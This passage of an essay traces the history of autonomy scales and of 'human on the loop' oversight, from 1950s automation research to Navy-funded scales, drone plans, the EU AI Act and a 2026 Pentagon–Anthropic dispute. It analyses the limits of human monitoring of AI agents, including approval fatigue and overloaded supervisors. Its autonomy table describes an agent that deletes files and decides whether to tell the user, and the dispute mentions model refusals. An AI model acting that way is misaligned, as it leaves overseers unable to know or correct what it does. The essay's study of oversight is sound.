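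The study of grant calls also comes from researchers with interests in the subject. Suchman, one of its three authors, helped lead CPSR in the 1980s. Another, Gururaja, discloses that military money partly supports his work, though not this project. Neither fact makes their reading of the calls wrong, and a reader who disagrees with their politics can check the quotations more easily than anyone can check Newell's memory of a weekend in 1954.

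Interviews with grant recipients also leave out people who turned the money down. The mathematician William Thurston needed funds for computing at Princeton and repeatedly received offers of military money. In *Military funding in mathematics* (1987), he reported that he had refused them and that more than one person criticized his refusal on ethical grounds. People who spoke out in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) sometimes lost opportunities, so others may have kept their doubts to themselves.

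Documents from the time could help correct some of these accounts. The Online Archive of California lists folders in Winograd's files on military funding at MIT and Stanford, and on a Stanford pledge about the missile defense program. Letters in such folders may show what researchers thought about the money while they were deciding whether to take it.

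## Where autonomy levels came from

The best-known autonomy scale appeared in 1978, in a report that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, wrote under a Navy contract. It has ten levels, and later scales for aircraft, cars and AI agents resemble it. Other people had already ranked machines by how much they did alone, and Sheridan's laboratory had also worked for NASA, the Air Force and a civilian ocean program, so the scale was not simply a military idea that passed into civilian use.

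### A list for air traffic and a scale for factories

In 1951 a group of psychologists led by Paul Fitts compared people with machines in a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. Their comparison became known as the Fitts list. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and using judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

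Fitts's group wrote for a partly military sponsor, the Air Navigation Development Board, which the Departments of Commerce and Defense had set up to plan a system for both civilian and military aircraft. Fitts had also run psychological research for the Air Force before he moved to Ohio State University.

A designer who follows the Fitts list gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it better, so the list has no levels. Licklider later divided work in a similar way, with people setting goals and computers doing calculations. The Fitts list leaves out shared decisions, such as when a computer proposes a new route for an aircraft and a controller accepts or rejects it. Later autonomy scales include such arrangements and rank them. Fitts's group also warned against assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines failed, but several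 levels on the later scales require people to do this.

In the 1950s, two decades before the Navy's report, James Bright of Harvard Business School studied factories and described 17 levels of mechanization, from work by hand up to a machine that anticipates what is needed and adjusts to provide it. Bright was more interested in what machines could do, and how much skill their operators would still need, than in whether the operator or the machine could overrule the other.

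### Working a mechanical arm on the Moon

The 1978 scale grew out of research on operating mechanical arms from a distance. In the 1940s R. C. Goertz began developing such arms at the Argonne nuclear laboratory so that technicians could handle radioactive material from behind a barrier. The technician moved one arm, and a second arm on the far side copied the motion and passed back any resistance it met. Argonne belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both civilian and military work.

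A remote arm that copies its operator's movements works well from behind a wall but badly across space, because signals take too long to travel. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, and at least 188 seconds for Mars. William Ferrell and Sheridan explained in IEEE Spectrum (1967) that operators cope with a delay by making a move, waiting to see the result and then making the next one. The time a job takes rises roughly in line with the delay. If a job needs 20 moves, the operator spends 52 seconds waiting for an arm on the Moon and more than an hour waiting for one on Mars.

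Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer beside the arm to carry out short stretches of work by itself. Under this arrangement, which they called supervisory control, the person would set one goal at a time, such as "pick up the block", and step in when the computer got stuck. If four such commands replaced the 20 moves, the waiting time for Mars would fall to about 12 and a half minutes.

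NASA paid for at least part of this work. Its catalogue lists a grant for *Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967), a conference paper on the same idea. The agency was still supporting research on delay at MIT in December 1970, when James Black finished the thesis *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*.

Ferrell and Sheridan credited an earlier machine of this kind to engineers at the Case Institute of Technology, who had made a computer-run arm to help a person with paralyzed limbs handle tableware. They also cited work on automatic hands by Marvin Minsky's AI group at MIT, which had ARPA funding. Military-funded AI therefore contributed something to supervisory control, but the need for such control was clear to anyone who wanted to operate a robotic arm on Mars or help a patient eat.

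### One experiment with two introductions

The Air Force also funded Sheridan's laboratory in the 1960s. The Air Force and NASA shared the cost of an early test of supervisory control, according to *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966), a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised.

Simon McCandlish persuaded three friends to spend several hundred hours as his subjects. They turned knobs to move a pair of jaws on a screen, pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could also hand over three delicate steps to automatic routines, which gripped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, or lowered the block and let go. While a routine ran, the knobs had no effect, but the person could switch the routine off.

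In the abstract of his thesis, McCandlish gave work under the sea and in space as the reasons for the research. The Air Force published a version under the same title in April 1967, but its abstract opened with the long-term aim of modeling how a person "commands and controls" a real-time information system (McCandlish, 1967). A foreword linked the project to information systems that would train their own operators. The description of the laboratory's other research also changed, from "manipulation" to "human decision making and motor skills".

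The experiment was the same in both versions, so the command-and-control purpose had little visible effect on its design. That purpose may still have been sincere, since the Air Force laboratory had helped pay for the work and a simple block on a screen could stand in for a more complicated system. A historian who found only the Air Force version would probably exaggerate the military's part in the research, while the only sign of the military aim in the thesis is a contract number.

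The Air Force abstract also reported findings that designers of coding agents might recognize. The automatic routines reduced the operators' strain more than they saved time, and they required more training than direct control. Operators also tended to want to see what a routine was doing, to stay confident that it was working as they had intended.

### The move under the sea

Research on operating machines in space had little support in the 1970s, and Sheridan's laboratory took up undersea work. One of its sponsors was Sea Grant, a program of the Commerce Department's ocean agency that funds university research. MIT Sea Grant's *Telemanipulators for Underwater Tasks* (1976) encouraged companies to develop remotely controlled arms for offshore industry. It cited a British estimate that 10 in every 1,000 North Sea divers died each year, 33 times the rate for coal miners. It also traced supervisory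 control to nuclear laboratories and the delay in signals to the Moon.

The Navy contract for the 1978 report began the following March. Its number, N00014-77-C-0256, links the report to the Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what engineers knew about controlling underwater vehicles and their arms remotely. It covered searching the seabed, recovering objects, the design of controls and displays, and the roles of the person and the computer.

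Civilian and Navy money continued to fund the work that followed. A graduate student, Thurston Brooks, built a system that could learn tasks such as taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box. According to *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979), Sea Grant funded the hardware and software, while the ONR funded the experiments and some of the theory. Brooks and Sheridan's first example was a remotely controlled vehicle that helped recover a hydrogen bomb lost off the coast of Spain in 1966, but most of their argument for such vehicles was about the cost and danger of sending people underwater.

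The title page of *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target* (Tani, July 1980) lists both a Sea Grant award and the Navy contract that had paid for the 1978 report. Tani was visiting from Japan's Atomic Energy Bureau, and his equipment included an arm designed at Argonne, so the project combined nuclear technology with Navy and civilian ocean funding.

Costs were split in a similar way outside MIT. *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible* (Bosse and Heckman, 1980) reports that the ONR sponsored Sheridan's research, the Navy's own laboratory paid for the arm, and the US Geological Survey paid for the vehicle. The Survey wanted to inspect offshore oil and gas equipment, and the Navy hoped to use the results for search, recovery and rescue.

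Even if the Navy did not originate supervisory control, it helped turn it into a field. The ONR program that supported the professor, Engineering Psychology, also paid the company Perceptronics to develop a command language for supervising remote arms. *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980) describes the language.

### The ten levels of 1978

Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The table illustrates each level with a coding agent that clears out old files.

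| Level | What the person and computer do | The coding agent |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes the whole decision and the computer only carries it out. | The user names the files and the agent deletes them. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. | The agent lists files that the user could delete. |
| 3 | The computer also recommends an option, which the person can ignore. | The agent recommends deleting last year's logs. |
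| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it. | The agent writes a deletion command for the user to run or discard. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. | The agent asks permission, then deletes the files. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. | The agent announces that it will delete the files in an hour. |
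| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the person afterward. | The agent deletes the files and reports it. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked. | The agent deletes the files and explains if the user asks. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person. | The agent deletes the files and reports it only if it thinks the user should know. |
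| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all. | The agent decides that the files should go, deletes them and may not mention it. |

The scale mixes several questions. Levels 2 to 5 are mostly about who chooses the action, level 6 is about whether the person has time to object, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterward. It isn't obvious that these belong in a single ranking. Someone might reasonably prefer an agent that deletes files without asking but always reports the deletion over one that asks permission but hides the other options it considered.

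The attention to reporting might come from the Navy's needs, although none of the ten levels mentions a vehicle, the sea or an enemy. An untethered submersible communicates by sound, which carries little information through water, so its designers have to decide which messages are worth sending. But a machine on Mars has a similar problem, which Sheridan had been thinking about for a decade.

Licklider distinguished a military design goal from a label by asking whether the work dealt with the details of a particular user's needs. The chapters on search and object recovery do, but the ten levels do not, which is probably one reason other fields adopted them so easily.

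### Four stages, and a scale for aircraft

Sheridan revised the scale in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, they divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high.

In air traffic control, for example, a system might gather radar data and predict a collision with almost no human help, but leave the controller to choose which aircraft should turn. A single number for the whole system would hide this difference. Parasuraman and colleagues thought designers could often heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information, but should be more careful about automating decisions when mistakes could have serious consequences. People who rely on a machine's decisions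 may stop checking them or lose the skill to make their own.

They also reworded the ten levels, and many later writers quote their version. At level 6, the person originally had "plenty of time" to stop the computer, but in the new version has only a "restricted time to veto" its action. A five-second countdown could meet the newer wording but would hardly satisfy the older one.

Even four stages cannot describe every system. DARPA's Pilot's Associate seems to have had more authority over flares than over evasive maneuvers, so a designer would need a separate set of four levels for each task.

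By the early 2000s, the Air Force Research Laboratory had a scale of ten Autonomous Control Levels for unmanned aircraft, which the Defense Department used in its long-term plans. The lowest level was an aircraft that a person guides remotely. Aircraft at higher levels could replan their own routes and then coordinate with a group, and the top level was fully autonomous swarms. Because the scale ranked capability, an aircraft could be near the top and still need an officer's approval before every attack.

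A fuller version of the Air Force scale rated aircraft separately on observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the steps of the "OODA loop" that the Air Force officer John Boyd used to describe combat. Military thinking clearly shaped this scale, from its categories to its coverage of group tactics. But Feng and colleagues' five user roles have nothing comparable, and the 1978 scale, which is closer to them, shows much less military influence.

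### Levels for cars

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, published six levels of driving automation in 2014, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over as long as those conditions hold, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

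Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and the US road safety agency had published similar levels in the two years before. These were civilian organizations working on a civilian problem. Regulators, manufacturers and drivers needed to know who was responsible for watching the road. The organizations may have known the 1978 scale, which was familiar to researchers who studied drivers and pilots, but their levels measured something different. SAE's levels depend on which parts of driving the car takes over and who has to be ready if it fails, and they do not include steps for listing options or asking for approval.

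The military contributed more to self-driving cars themselves than to the levels used to classify them. DARPA held races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and several engineers who took part later led commercial projects. But every vehicle had to drive itself, so the organizers had no use for levels.

### The Pentagon's advisers reject the idea

The strongest official criticism of autonomy levels came from the Defense Department's own advisers. A Defense Science Board task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and found them "not particularly helpful" for designing autonomous systems and in some ways "counter-productive".

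The task force objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. A drone might fly itself to an area, photograph what a person chooses, and return to base automatically if it loses contact. Rating that drone a level 6 would give a designer almost no information about any of these phases.

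The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework that would require designers to specify which decisions the person makes and which the computer makes. This division can change with the phase of the mission and with a person's place in the organization, since a vehicle's operator and a mission commander need different things from the same machine. Designers would also have to state what they give up with each choice. For example, a drone that replans its own route might save the operator work but make its next move harder to predict.

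The task force thought the military was using too little autonomy and that a poor way of thinking about autonomy was holding the technology back. It named automatic landing and return to base among the proven abilities that deserved wider use. The board is an independent advisory committee, so its conclusions did not bind the department.

The next year, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) made a broader attack and named the report as its immediate catalyst. One of the myths was that clearly separated levels of autonomy exist, according to a list on a University of Colorado Boulder page. Another was that autonomy has a single dimension. Bradshaw and colleagues argued that it has at least two: whether a machine can manage without help, and whether it is free to direct itself. A coding agent, for example, might be able to delete files competently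 but not have permission to, or the reverse.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and their coauthor Matthew Johnson worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which has done research for DARPA, the ONR and NASA. This suggests that defense money supported both the people who developed autonomy levels and some of the people who wanted to abandon them, which makes it hard to call levels the military view. Their affiliation doesn't show who paid for the essay, however.

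The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan had made a similar complaint about the Fitts list in 1963. He argued that people and machines complement each other, so comparing them to see which is better is a mistake.

### The scale reaches AI agents

Sheridan and Ferrell introduced supervisory control to AI researchers in *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*, which they presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1969, nine years before the ten levels appeared. The levels were familiar in AI by 2020, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticized them in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a single line from human control to computer control leads designers to think that more of one must mean less of the other. A digital camera combines both, since it sets its own focus and exposure but lets the photographer decide what to shoot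 and override the settings.

Some AI researchers have borrowed from SAE's levels of driving automation instead. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind cited SAE's levels as an example of how a shared scale can help people discuss progress and policy. The scale in *Agents of Chaos* probably borrows from SAE's too, since it uses the same numbering and, in both, level 3 means the system must be able to hand over to a person.

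But the ability to hand over control is much older than either scale. In a diagram of supervisory control, Bosse and Heckman described the submersible's computer as one that "knows when to stop for help". Any designer who leaves a machine to work alone for a while will probably want that ability, even without knowing about the Navy's research.

The 2025 scale by Feng and colleagues is closer to the 1978 scale, because both rank systems by what is left for the person to do. But the 1978 scale describes one decision, while the 2025 scale describes the user's role across a whole task. If the coding agent asks before it deletes the old files, that is level 5 on the 1978 scale. On the 2025 scale, the user is an approver if the agent did everything else alone and asked only because deletion is consequential. If the two had been planning the cleanup together, the user would be a collaborator or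 a consultant.

If the agent deletes the files without asking and records it in a log, the user is an observer on the 2025 scale. On the 1978 scale, the deletion falls at level 7 or 8, depending on whether a log counts as telling someone. Levels 9 and 10 have no real equivalent in the 2025 scale, because an observer can always look at the log and press the off-switch. That is an improvement, since a person can hardly supervise an agent that chooses what to reveal. The 2025 scale also has no clear place for level 6, where the agent gives advance warning. That warning may be what an observer most needs, because an off-switch is of little use once the files are gone.

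Neither scale accounts for whether the deletion can be undone. Deleting a file that has a backup ranks the same as deleting the only copy of someone's thesis. For a user, that difference may matter more than one or two levels of autonomy.

### How much the Navy's money explains

Good evidence links the Navy's report to civilian work. Sheridan helped write the early papers on supervisory control, the 1978 scale and the 2000 revision, and Shneiderman later discussed the scale as an established way of thinking about AI. The report's connection to particular scales for AI agents is weaker. Those scales borrow most clearly from SAE's levels, which came from civilian organizations and may or may not draw on the Navy's report.

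The order of events suggests that the general idea did not have a military origin. Bright had ranked factory machines by level in the 1950s, and supervisory control was already at least ten years old when the Navy contract began. But the Navy paid for the ranking that Sheridan and Verplank added, which was based on who decides, who can object and who finds out. This ranking is the part of their work most relevant to AI oversight.

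The laboratory would probably have written the ten levels for another sponsor. NASA had paid it to study the same relationship between a person and a distant computer, and Sea Grant was paying it to build undersea equipment. Neither would have needed to change the ten levels. But all three sponsors wanted machines for dangerous places, and a bank or a hospital might have asked for something different.

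The military did more to spread autonomy levels than to invent them. The ONR supported a group of researchers who worked on supervision, and the Defense Department funded so many studies of levels that its advisers eventually had to review them. The evidence that this funding had a lasting influence is weaker. The Defense Science Board criticized levels as a tool for designing systems, so their continued use for other purposes doesn't show that they outlived their usefulness. SAE uses them to say who must watch the road, and Feng and colleagues want them for certificates. A crude scale may work well enough for those purposes, which would explain why levels survived even if the Navy had no lasting influence.

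Letters from the time could change this assessment. Brooks and Sheridan thanked Gerald Malecki, who monitored their contract for the ONR, for his advice as well as his supervision. If Malecki asked for a scale, or suggested what it should measure, the Navy's part in the idea was larger than the published reports indicate.

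## Where "human on the loop" came from

Civilian engineers were using the phrase "human in the loop" by 1965. "Human on the loop" appeared, as "man on the loop", in a 2009 US Air Force plan for drones, and civilian writers on AI were using it within ten years. The arrangement it describes is decades older. The military seems to have contributed a name for it and speed as a strong reason to prefer it.

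### Two kinds of loop

As DiNapoli recounts in *The End of the Loop* (2026), M. J. Pedelty's 1965 review of artificial intelligence, written for NASA, divided control systems into closed-loop systems "without a human in the loop" and systems with a human in it. Engineers may well have used the phrase earlier, since they were already familiar with control loops.

In a closed loop, a machine measures the result of its action and uses that measurement to choose its next action. A thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. If the thermostat breaks and someone works the switch by hand while watching a thermometer, that person is in the loop, because without them the heating would stop responding to the room's temperature.

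Air Force planners were also thinking of John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. A person in a combat loop is a working part, as in a thermostat's loop, but also adds a delay that an enemy can exploit. Someone who uses "on the loop" for an office chatbot may not realize that the phrase once described a competition for speed.

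### What the Air Force planned

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) listed ten assumptions about the future of drones. One was that good command and control would make supervisory control possible, and the plan gave "man on the loop" in parentheses as an equivalent term. The planners put the phrase in quotation marks, so they may have taken it from elsewhere.

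The planners expected that by 2047 computers would complete the OODA loop in microseconds or nanoseconds. Machines would make some decisions themselves, and people would increasingly be "on the loop", which the planners explained as "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

The planners wrote that political and military leaders first had to settle whether machines should be allowed to decide to kill, in what circumstances and with what limits, and who would be responsible for mistakes. They wanted this debate to happen soon so that it would guide the technology.

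If leaders allowed some autonomy, commanders would set the amount for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for troops. The people monitoring the mission could override the system or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously". The Air Force had therefore already allowed for changes within a mission, which the Defense Science Board later said autonomy levels ignored.

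The promise of an override is hard to reconcile with the forecast about speed. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal. In that time, a machine that needed one microsecond per loop would complete its loop 250,000 times. A person on the loop could still set limits beforehand, such as forbidding a type of attack, and could end the mission or switch the system off afterward, but could not stop any particular decision.

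### Fewer pilots, and a radio link that might fail

Staffing was the other reason for the change. In 2009 each operator could control only one aircraft, and a drone might spend several hours a day flying between its base and the area it was watching. The US Air Force wanted one pilot and four sensor operators to handle up to four aircraft during such uneventful periods. It expected to need up to 40% fewer operators for transit flights.

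With one pilot and one sensor operator per aircraft, four aircraft would need eight people. The new arrangement would need three fewer pilots, cutting the total by 37.5% to five. The planners described this early step as automation "with man in the loop" and limited it to benign flying. They expected one pilot to direct a whole swarm in later decades.

Both reasons for putting people on the loop also make supervision harder. A faster machine leaves less time to catch a mistake, and each extra aircraft takes a share of the supervisor's attention. The planners saw the need for better displays and controls, but they set a target for the number of aircraft per pilot and none for the quality of supervision. They could have specified, for example, how quickly a pilot with four aircraft should notice that one had left its route.

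An override also works only if it reaches the aircraft. The planners admitted that nobody could guarantee this, because equipment fails and enemies jam signals. They recommended keeping crewed aircraft in case the links failed or leaders lacked the political will to use autonomous strikes. A drone that loses its link no longer has anyone on the loop. The same is true of a coding agent on a remote server if its user's connection drops, unless the agent stops and waits.

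### Generals, campaigners and regulators

Other officers took up the phrase. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Colonel Brandon Baker wanted to take the man "out of the loop" and put him "on the loop" in a later Air Force plan for small drones. Baker meant that a pilot would be in charge of a largely autonomous fleet instead of flying one aircraft. A human would still decide on airstrikes, and so would remain in the loop for those decisions.

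In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was in charge of North America's air defense, told a Senate hearing that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop". He wanted decisions made at "the speed of relevance", with people making only the choices that ethically required a human. DiNapoli also quotes Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's chief AI officer, who said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

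A White House framework from the same year, however, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials seem to have been most willing to give up human approval of each attack when the enemy was fast and the weapon was small.

Opponents of autonomous weapons helped spread the vocabulary. In *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report, Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three groups. Weapons with a human in the loop could use force only on a human command. Those with a human on the loop could select targets and attack while an operator watched and could override them. Those with a human out of the loop needed no human input. Human Rights Watch thus turned "on the loop," which the Air Force had used to describe a way of working, into a category of weapon that a treaty could mention.

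Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. This qualification is easy to miss when people repeat only the three labels.

The European Commission's expert group on AI used the terms for civilian systems in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. It listed a human in the loop, a human on the loop and a "human in command" as ways to achieve oversight. A human in the loop could intervene in every decision, which the group considered "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human on the loop could intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. This is a broader job than the Air Force's because it begins before the system runs.

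Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but uses neither loop phrase. It requires designs that let people understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under the article, supervisors should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

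Article 14 nonetheless contains both arrangements. The stop button is for someone on the loop. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which puts those people in the loop. The article sets out these duties without using either term, whereas Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote the "human-on-the-loop model" into its standard for government agents.

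### What the Pentagon's directive asks for

The Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, the same month as the Human Rights Watch report. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

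The word "appropriate" allows for very different degrees of human control. An officer might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding where to place a weapon, what it may attack and how long it may run. In the second case, the weapon could select its own targets for an hour and still meet the standard. This flexibility is useful to a department that buys both rifles and missile defenses, but it makes compliance hard for an outsider to check.

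The directive's category for weapons that an operator supervises and can stop corresponds to "on the loop". Senior officials must review proposals for most autonomous weapons, but supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks and don't target people. The exception is understandable because nobody can approve every shot at a volley of rockets, but a supervisor also has the least time to notice a mistake during such attacks.

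The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the requirement for human judgment. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the directive's rules as US policy. But the directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. That became important when a supplier asked for limits of its own.

### A supplier that wanted limits

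In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's Claude models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

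Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so limiting surveillance to what was "lawful" was not enough. He accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

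Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company out of defense contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

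Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department then made the designation under two laws.

Courts have disagreed about the designations. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views. She said the department was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to treat the company as a risk after it refused the department's terms.

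On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other systems.

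The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access the military's version of Claude. The company could not see how the department used it and could enforce its two limits only through the contract, so in the terms of this debate it was neither in the loop nor on it. The appeals court's majority, however, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

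The majority's worry applies even without such access, because a model can refuse a request due to how its developer trained it, without anyone intervening. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than the government one. But any supplier's model might do the same, and by Lin's account the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models. That left the government's claim that it could not trust the company.

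In this dispute, the developer wanted a firm limit on autonomous weapons and the military customer wanted to keep the decision for itself, which complicates a simple account of military customers imposing their ideas on civilian developers. Directive 3000.09 still applied under the demand for "all lawful uses", so the department was not asking for weapons without human judgment. But a limit in the contract would have bound the department even if it later rewrote the directive.

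Anthropic doesn't always want a person to approve what its models do either. Its coding agent, for example, uses an automated check. The company had reason to treat the two cases differently, since a user can often restore a deleted file. The military reasons similarly when it keeps people in the loop for nuclear weapons and on the loop for small drones.

### Whether people on the loop notice

Fitts's group had doubted in 1951 that people could monitor automatic machines well, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known version of the argument in 1983. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in an experiment published in 1993. In 30-minute sessions at a simulated cockpit, their subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the subjects were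 supposed to notice and correct.

Subjects whose system stayed equally reliable throughout caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system switched between high and low reliability caught about 82%. The difference emerged after roughly 20 minutes. When subjects had only the gauges to watch, they did well whether the reliability changed or not.

These results suggest that people stop checking a machine that behaves consistently, especially when they have other work, so a dependable machine may not be easy to supervise. Giving supervisors nothing else to do might help, but employers mostly want people on the loop so that those people can do other work or watch more machines. The subjects were not professional pilots responsible for real aircraft, who might have been more careful.

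Professionals made a related mistake in the 2003 Iraq war. On March 23 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the returning aircraft as an enemy missile, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. On April 2 another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board later reported that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board recommended involving operators more and giving them more control.

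The Patriot crews had training, a clear duty to watch and a display designed for the purpose, but some of them still accepted a wrong classification. A crew that waits to investigate a real missile may die, so believing a warning is often sensible, and it would be unfair to blame inattention alone. A supervisor who has no independent way of knowing that the machine is wrong can't tell when to use an off-switch.

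The evidence about AI agents is newer and more limited. In Anthropic's 2026 test, most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, but they were in the loop, responding to a question. The 1993 experiment is closer to watching a log, and it supports the same conclusion.

The job quickly becomes impossible when one person supervises many agents. If 20 coding agents each need a decision every ten minutes, the person has 30 seconds for each decision. That might be enough to approve a change to one line of code, but not to work out whether a new program leaks customers' data.

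Even 30 seconds is optimistic, because it assumes that the decisions arrive one at a time, evenly spaced. Suppose instead that they arrive at random and each takes *s* seconds to judge. The person is then busy for a fraction *ρ* = *s*/30 of the time, and a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before they look at a new decision as

*ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*)).

The average wait is 20 seconds if each judgment takes 20 seconds, and about two minutes if each takes 27. At 30 seconds, the backlog grows without limit. An agent that needs approval sits idle during the wait, but an agent with a person on the loop keeps acting and may have been making things worse for two minutes by the time the person looks.

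Fatigue would make matters worse. In Anthropic's test, the refusal rate had dropped to about 5% by the fiftieth decision, which a person making one decision every 30 seconds would reach in 25 minutes. Over an eight-hour day, that person would make 960 decisions. If one in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), about one would come up each day. Someone who caught 13.6% of them, the overall rate in the test, would stop one roughly every eight days.

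The supervisor could do much better if software approved the routine decisions and passed on only the doubtful ones. If it passed on one in ten, the person would have five minutes for each. But the software would then be doing most of the supervising, and the person would depend on it to identify the doubtful decisions.

### Objections to the metaphor

Some military lawyers and officers now want to stop describing human control in terms of a loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects first that nobody can say where a loop begins and ends. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The same driver is in the loop if the loop includes turning the system on and steering, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance.

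The problem is worse for the Air Force's planned drone wingmen, which would follow general instructions from a pilot in another aircraft. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considered a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop, while others might say the pilot is on the loop. Coding agents raise the same problem. A user who approves a plan and then watches the agent work is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the commands it runs. If the agent starts other agents whose logs the user never sees, the user is out of the loop for those agents' work.

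DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, so someone who clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop. DiNapoli's remaining objections are that the phrase draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system, and makes it tempting for officials to add a person somewhere in the process and call the problem solved. Anthropic's test is good evidence for the objection about quality, since every tester was in the loop.

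DiNapoli proposes that the department judge AI used in targeting by "meaningful human control", which people can establish at several stages, including design. He believes the department already applies something like this standard piecemeal. "Meaningful" could become as elastic as "appropriate" or "on the loop", so he also proposes a baseline test. The change would at least focus attention on how much control a person has rather than where the person is.

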